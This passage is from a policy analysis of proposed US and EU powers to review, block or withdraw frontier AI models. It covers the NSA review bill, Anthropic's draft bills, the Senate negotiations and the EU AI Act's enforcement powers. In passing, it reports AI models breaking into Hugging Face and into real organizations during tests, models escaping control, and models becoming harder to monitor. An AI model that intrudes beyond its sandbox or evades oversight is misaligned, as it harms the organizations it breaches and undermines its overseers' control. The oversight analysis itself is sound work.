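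In the previous Congress, a U.S. Senate bill proposed a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, also in the Commerce Department.

### Gottheimer's NSA review

The American AI Security Act would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the bill in September and introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would test the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

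If the bill were law and a developer submitted a model on March 1, the NSA would have until March 31 to finish its checks, or until April 30 if it used the single extension described in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA recommended a stronger filter against requests for help with hacking, the developer would normally have to add it before releasing the model. If the NSA instead recommended giving the model only to vetted organizations, its advice would work as a veto on public release.

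If April 30 passes without a completed review, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from a slow agency. But the models that take longest to test may well be the most dangerous, and an understaffed agency would let them through by missing the deadline. Congress could reduce that risk by letting officials ask a judge for more time when early results look bad.

The bill would leave the Commerce Department to write detailed regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department. Developers would want to know what evidence the NSA needs before it recommends a change, and who decides if they think a recommendation is unnecessary or technically impossible. Without a rule for settling such disputes, the NSA would in practice decide them.

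Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances, since some of the knowledge needed to test a model for weapons risks is classified. He also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he acknowledged that responsible companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm."

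However, the NSA is an awkward choice of judge because it collects foreign intelligence and may want to use some of the hacking abilities it finds. A review before release would also have come too late to prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, since those models had never been released. And the review could miss a model that is prone to escaping its developer's control but wouldn't be much help to someone building a weapon.

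### The Senate's unpublished draft

Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, have been negotiating a broader bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what people involved in the talks told Reuters in September. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

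According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would shift some of the burden of proof to developers. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are in biology, officials could ask the company to justify its safeguards without first proving that the model was dangerous.

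A duty of care imposed by Congress would also close the main gap in the state laws, which is that a developer can delete promises from its own safety framework. If reasonable developers test their biology filters before a release, a company that skipped the test could be in breach even if its own framework did not require it. However, "reasonable" will mean little until officials or courts have applied it to some cases, and an industry this young has few settled practices to compare a company with.

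The senators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Warner, who was reviewing the bill in September, thought it well-intentioned but said much of it was about reporting incidents after they happened. The senators also planned to override state AI laws, which would have lost them Democratic votes.

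The bill has seemed close to introduction more than once. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week, but they then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

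On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no consensus on which ideas belonged in a final law, whether to override state rules, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. An analyst at Georgetown University suggested that Democrats try to fit their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. The goals AP lists from that framework include protecting children and limiting electricity costs, but not stopping dangerous models, so a bill with a power to block releases would need to go well beyond it.

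### Approval before release

Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Maria Cantwell of Washington could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes the plan she published on October 7. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that developers met the standards before they released covered models. If Congress made passing the audit a condition of release, developers would have to hold a covered model until it passed. The plan is only an outline, and a bill would still have to establish who could overrule an auditor who was wrong.

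A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go much further and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which covers systems that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks or take away human control. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would also temporarily halt some advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would need the department's authorization to build or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before releasing them. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

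This is the clearest case of a default that favors waiting. A model would stay unreleased while the department was undecided, and poor tests would hold it back instead of letting it through. The default would hold back useful models too, and a new department would have to hire experts and develop tests before it could approve anything.

An order to stop a model works only if the developer can carry it out, so Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, including by cutting off users. Neither a shutdown nor an order to withdraw a model would reach copies that people had already downloaded.

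Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, published a roadmap in November that calls for government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump remains the larger obstacle to such a power. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," WLRN reports.

### Anthropic's June proposal

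Anthropic has made two proposals to let the government block a release, the second much narrower than the first. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the model didn't meet high standards.

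The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and that have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's own account of the risks.

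A government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer hadn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

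Only the last of these would require officials to prove danger, and even then they would rely on someone else's finding. The others are much easier to establish. For example, if SecureBio had been the required evaluator for OpenAI's Astra model, the agency could have examined whether four business days was enough time for testing without deciding how dangerous Astra was. This is a sensible way to deal with weak tests, because a developer would lose out by obstructing them.

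The framework is milder than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. A new airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the framework, a developer would publish its test results when it released a model, and the agency would respond afterwards, so the first dangerous model could reach the public. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation or, "in extreme cases," restrict models already in use. Anthropic also presented the framework as a range of "possible approaches" and suggested that governments might begin with a lighter one.

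One version of the plan would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could protect a dangerous model from any action based on its danger. Anthropic saw this problem and proposed that agencies rate evaluators on the rigor of their work and assign highly rated ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. That would make evaluators more independent than letting developers pick from a list of licensed firms, as the FRONTIER Act would.

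### What changed in the October draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as turning the June ideas into legislation. The draft kept most of the duties to test and publish but cut back the power to block a release.

| | June framework | October draft |
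|---|---|---|
| Risks that could justify blocking | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Grounds for acting | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
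| Other federal agencies | No limit proposed | May not suspend a model |
| State laws | Congress should override them only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The most important change is that in October, an imminent catastrophe became a condition for blocking a model at all, and officials had to persuade a judge first. In June, Anthropic had listed going through the courts as one possible limit on the agency, and suggested that officials might act first and get a judge's approval later if a catastrophe was imminent.

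Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help a small group build a biological weapon within a year and that the model's filters are poor. Under the June draft, the agency could probably have acted on that finding. Under the October draft, the developer could argue that nothing was imminent because no such group was known to exist.

The government could respond too slowly even to a clear emergency. An evaluator that identified an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. If it found the risk on Monday morning and the developer planned to release the model on Thursday, the report might not arrive until that day. The Commerce Department would then have to prepare a case and find a judge while people were already using the model.

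The draft was also less strict about evaluators. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that AI companies could pay them directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A developer's business partner might meet that condition.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

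Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline within three days of Fable 5's release. Under the October draft, it would first have needed a judge's order based on an imminent catastrophe, and no other federal agency could have stepped in.

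That criticism is serious, but the June directive rested on doubtful legal authority and gave Anthropic no specific reasons, so the government might have lost in court. A narrower power that courts would uphold could be more useful than a broad one that they might strike down. The FRONTIER Act would also close off other federal routes for dealing with an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order immediately.

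In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of officials using rules against it than of officials lacking the power to control everyone. He also objected to the timing, because he thought Anthropic was trying to override state laws before the Republican Congress ended, in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

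He quotes a milder verdict from Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who analyzed the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" but thought new bills should go further than one written in July because political support for safety had grown. He found that the draft gave officials almost no power to write new rules and weaker authority to shut down a model. He preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on some points, including its provisions for continuous auditing and auditors' access to information.

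Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company that policymakers had wanted to see the June ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He said the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published in thezvi.

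That description fits the June framework better than the October draft. A model can have dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards long before a catastrophe is imminent. If Cimino described Anthropic's aim correctly, the company should remove the word "imminent" from its bill.

Cimino promised that Anthropic would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported that the company would revise the draft. In November, Amodei asked Congress for embedded evaluators and speed limits. These would add a good deal to the draft, but they don't settle what officials must prove before blocking a release.

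### Political favoritism and retaliation

Anthropic has good reason to fear a government that can stop its products. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safeguards that prevented the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The label put hundreds of millions of dollars in existing contracts at risk and could have shut Anthropic out of defense contracting. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin called the government's actions "illegal and baseless." She wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics," and she barred the Pentagon from enforcing the label.

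A power to block releases would let hostile officials do more harm to a frontier developer, because a developer that can't release a model may lose its lead within months. Bullock acknowledged this in his comments on the October draft, writing that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a President could use against a company he disliked.

But the ruling also shows how a well-written law can help. The statute set conditions and procedures, so Judge Lin could find that the Pentagon had misread it and skipped required steps. If Congress let officials block any model they considered "unsafe," a judge would have much less to compare their decision with, so the Senate negotiators would need to define the word carefully.

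Amodei proposed limiting the power to block a release to the four named risks. That would keep officials from openly blocking a model over the political opinions in its answers or its maker's refusal of a defense contract. It would do less to stop them from using one of the risks as a pretext, because almost every frontier model has some hacking ability they could claim to be worried about.

Requiring written findings makes it harder for officials to act on a pretext. The FRONTIER Act would require such findings for emergency orders, and the June framework would tie any action to a listed violation. Officials would have to identify the missing report or the evaluator's conclusion, and a judge could check whether it existed. Anthropic also proposed that an agency hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. A company could then defend itself by showing that officials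 had ignored a competitor's equally dangerous model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said other models could reproduce the demonstration that got Fable 5 withdrawn.

Judges offer the strongest protection, but it matters when they become involved. Under the October draft, a judge would decide before the government could stop anything, which protects companies much better than the public. Under the Senate draft, the government could apparently block a model first and leave the company to sue. The best compromise, which Anthropic suggested in June, would let officials impose a temporary block in an emergency, which would end after a fixed period unless a court upheld it. This would protect the public immediately and require a President who abused the power to defend the decision in court within weeks. The FRONTIER Act gives companies less protection than this, since a court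 generally couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

None of this prevents officials from favoring a friendly company by letting it release a dangerous model, and in that case a court would have no order to review. The most useful safeguard against this is an evaluator's right to publish. If an evaluator had publicly warned that a model was unsafe, officials would at least have to explain why they hadn't blocked it.

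Companies face political pressure even without a law, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found in June. A narrow power with published conditions would be easier to challenge than the improvised methods officials have already used, provided Congress also limited those methods.

### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Critics also worry that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a conservative commentary, cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic drafted rules that would apply to itself. Both are reasons to look closely at who would bear the cost, but neither shows that the rules are bad, since a company may sincerely want regulation.

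Amuse on X worries mainly about a shortage of approved evaluators, comparing it to a country where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months to get. A large company could survive the wait, but a new one might run out of money, so the shortage would work like a ban. Amuse on X accepts that the FRONTIER Act exempts small developers from licensed verification, but wants proof that there will be enough verifiers to serve companies as they grow.

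A deadline helps small companies plan, and Gottheimer's bill would limit the wait to 60 days. S. 2938 would be harder on them because it has no deadline and its minimum fine of $1 million a day is the same for a start-up as for Google. It also defines anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as a developer, so a small company that adapted an open-weight model for hospitals might have to take part in federal testing.

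Exempting small companies completely would miss new developers that have little revenue but can still build a dangerous model. Anthropic's June framework handles this better than the FRONTIER Act does. The act's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending. Under the framework, spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would be enough, so a developer spending that much would be covered even if it had few customers.

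## The European Union's AI Act and its power to withdraw a model

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, already lets officials block an AI model, a power Congress is still debating. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict an advanced model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, who don't need its approval to release a model. By early December the office had sent developers questions, but the Commission had not announced a restriction or a fine.

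### Models above 10^25 operations

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (July 2025) noted that this covered every frontier model of the time. These duties don't depend on a developer's revenue, unlike the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act.

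A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials should therefore hear about a large model before its release. The developer can argue that the model's characteristics make it less risky than its size suggests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

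The European Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold. The grounds it lists include the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. This power partly solves the problem of strong models trained on less compute, such as GPT-5. But the Commission may have little evidence about a small model's abilities until people are already using it.

The rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. They took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, has the later deadline, while the models Anthropic has released since August 2025 must comply now.

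### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties, which Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also summarizes:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
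- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

The duty to reduce risks covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, which matters for models used internally. The Act generally applies once a developer places a model on the market, but putting the model into the developer's own system can count as doing so. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

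A developer could still argue that a model used only by its staff in California isn't on the European market. The FRONTIER Act avoids this argument by explicitly mentioning internal use.

Article 55 doesn't define how much risk is too much or require outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, covers both subjects. It was published on July 10, 2025.

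### The developer decides what risk is acceptable

The news site Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went further than the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 55 requires a developer that doesn't sign to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

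The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a safety framework much like those companies had already written for themselves. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The Code's list fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no cybersecurity threshold.

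The developer then divides each risk into tiers and states in advance which safeguards each tier would require. For biological weapons, the bottom tier might be a model that provides nothing beyond what is in a textbook, the next a model that helps trained biologists, and the top a model that helps novices. The developer also has to estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

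Before release, the developer works through a full assessment:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates each risk.
3. It compares the results with its own criteria and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but may release a model only if they find that its risk is within that level. This requirement is stricter than a promise to "consider" safety, but developers still judge their own models.

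The AI Office receives more information than California's Attorney General does. It gets the unredacted framework and every update within five business days after the developer confirms them. Each update must come with a log of what changed and why. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art," so the office can object if a developer's tiers are much weaker than its competitors'. California's law sets no comparable standard.

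The AI Office may have little time to object before a first release. Suppose a new signatory notifies the Commission on February 1, 2027, and plans to release its model on March 15. It must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the release. Both deadlines fall on March 1. The AI Office might not receive the document until March 8, which would leave it one week to object before the release. The Code does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

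After release, developers must keep monitoring the model and review their framework at least once a year. A near miss can require an earlier review. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that developers must report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure to regulators within two days. New York's and Illinois's laws allow 72 hours.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

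Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one that has already passed the process, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

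The first exception makes sense for small updates, since fully testing every minor version would use up a limited supply of outside evaluators. It should not cover a model that is clearly more capable than the last one. The second is more worrying, because a shortage of evaluators would let a dangerous model go without an outside check. At least at first, the developer would judge whether it had searched hard enough for evaluators.

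Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code doesn't give any evaluator permanent access to the company. METR's place inside Anthropic comes from a private agreement, and the Code would not prevent Anthropic from ending it.

An early draft gave officials a larger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a promise of independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators." In the final system, the AI Office can test a model when it has grounds to, but developers don't have to submit every new model for testing.

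The Code also leaves the developer to appoint the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warned that small evaluators can come to depend on fees from the companies they assess. It proposed a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators, who would rotate after a set period. It calculated that if leading companies each contributed 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. That looks affordable, and the fund would remove the conflict of interest that troubled critics of Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

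### What the Commission can do to a developer

In the text of the AI Act that the European Commission publishes online, the Commission's main powers are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures against a model) and 101 (fines). A separate regulation from July 2026 adds emergency measures.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
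| Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Order emergency measures, including keeping a model off the market | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act |
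| Impose a fine | The developer has broken the Act or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials who are evaluating a model demand its weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they tested. OpenAI gave Apollo Research far less access, and Apollo couldn't have fined it for refusing. However, the Commission gets its access for a particular evaluation, not permanently.

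When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's business with Anthropic would count against it, and even METR's unpaid agreements might be a concern. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify such experts, which is sensible because most people who can test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them.

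Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission would normally need to evaluate a model before requiring a better biology filter, although the article doesn't set that condition for requiring the developer to withdraw the model.

Read literally, this makes the harsher measure easier to use. Courts would probably not accept that reading, because withdrawing a model is hardly "necessary and appropriate" if a better filter would remove the danger. The Commission also doesn't need to evaluate a model before fining its developer for breaking Article 55. Still, Congress could learn from the drafting and put the power to require a repair beside the power to withdraw a product.

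During talks with the AI Office, the developer may offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The FRONTIER Act lacks this useful power.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could pay up to €900 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

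Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that an earlier draft allowed only 14. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU's treaties, a company can also ask the EU's courts to annul other binding Commission decisions, but these generally stay in force during the case unless a judge suspends them.

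### Release without approval

A developer that has finished its own assessment can release its model without waiting for the AI Office, and the model stays on the market unless the office acts. In that respect the Act resembles the American bills more than the approval system for new medicines.

The Commission can use emergency measures to keep a model from being made available before it causes harm, without first finishing an investigation or proving an infringement. It needs a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would establish a violation unless the developer rebuts it. This standard is easier to meet than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act. But even if a model is dangerous, the Commission can't block it without this initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

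Suppose an inside source tells the AI Office that a model due out on Friday helps novices make a pathogen and that its developer skipped the required tests. The missing tests suggest a violation of Article 55, and the biological danger makes the case urgent, so the Commission could block the release. If the developer had done every test carefully and reached a defensible but mistaken conclusion, blocking the release would be harder to justify legally.

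A developer might also challenge the emergency power. The Commission created it in a regulation that the Act authorizes to set procedures for evaluations and fines. The Act's own articles let the Commission "request" that a developer take a model off the market, and fine the developer if it refuses. A company could argue that procedural rules can't expand this into a power to issue immediate orders. The regulation also sets no time limit for an emergency measure, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after at most 45 days.

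Any order would apply only to the European market, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. Losing Europe would be expensive enough to influence most companies, but the order wouldn't contain a model that attacks computer systems across borders.

### The first requests to developers

The Commission began receiving information about the summer's incidents before it could enforce the rules. On July 31, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cited officials who said both companies had told them about the break-ins before making them public. OpenAI's incident was the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's incident, Claude models got into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

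The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. So most of the companies contacted were answering questions about copyright and transparency, which is little evidence of how closely the office is checking for catastrophic risk.

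On September 11, after further questions about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers needed "to get their house in order." He warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail about the safety requests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

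The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, and a developer that gives a misleading answer can be fined. But more than three months after its powers took effect, the Commission is still only asking questions.

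Employees and others who work with developers can also report to the AI Office through a tool that lets them answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. An OpenAI engineer who was afraid to approach Apollo after the October dismissals could use this tool instead.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say it doesn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Their argument has some basis in the text, which defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. OpenAI is clearly the provider of the models it sells, but perhaps not of one it has never released.

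Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 supports her, since it requires developers to reduce risks that stem from development, and the word "development" would have little meaning there if every risk before release were exempt. The Code also supports her, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce risks during development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

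Both readings seem possible, and the EU's courts would have to choose between them if the Commission imposed a penalty and the company appealed. If the lawyers are right, the EU could recall a released model that helps hackers, but might have no authority over an unreleased model that does the hacking itself. Companies are also using unreleased models for more of their own research, so the part of development outside the Commission's authority would keep growing.

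Even if the Commission wins that argument, its options are better suited to released models, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's availability on the market. To make a company stop using a model internally, officials would probably have to evaluate the model first and describe the stop as a safeguard.

### Criticism from industry and safety groups

Technology companies lobbied the EU to loosen the Act after it passed, and the US government also objected, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027. Some systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Virkkunen said this was "not about backing down" but about having technical standards ready first.

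The delay didn't extend to frontier models. The Commission's current text, which includes the amendments, keeps the powers over general-purpose models that the EU enacted in 2024. But the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and would face heavy pressure if it withdrew a leading American model. A regulator independent of the EU's executive might find that decision easier.

Safety groups think the Commission relies too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about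 computing power and test results.

The Commission calls its technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and says it may turn to formal powers if the talks aren't sufficient. Talks can get a filter repaired faster than a court case would. But a developer can spend months in talks while it sells the model, and the public can't see whether they are working.

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, to support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* and Mätzler. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can alert the office to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, so the office can test a model without hiring every specialist itself.

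Virkkunen has said that some companies, under competitive pressure, may release products they haven't tested enough. She also said that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Under the Code, the company makes that judgment first. The Commission can overrule it but will need its own evidence, and evaluating the model would be the best way to get it.

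## Permanent inspectors in nuclear power, meat, banking and aviation

The European Commission can send officials into an AI developer for a particular evaluation, but no law yet provides for a permanent inspector there. The United States has kept government inspectors inside nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and large banks for decades. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners, and Amodei based his proposed power to block releases on aircraft certification.

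| | Who inspects | Who pays | Who can order a stop | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Resident federal inspectors | Plant operators, through fees to the regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A licensed plant keeps running |
| Meat plants | Federal inspectors | Taxpayers, except for overtime and holidays | Inspectors for a production line, their agency for a whole plant | The plant can't sell its meat |
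| Large banks | Federal examiners | Mostly the banks, through fees | The supervising agency | The bank carries on |
| New aircraft designs | Largely the manufacturer's own staff, under federal supervision | The manufacturer pays its staff | The Federal Aviation Administration | The aircraft can't carry passengers |

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, first stationed inspectors at plants in a 1974 trial, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. It launched the full program in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. Plant employees can take safety concerns directly to the inspectors.

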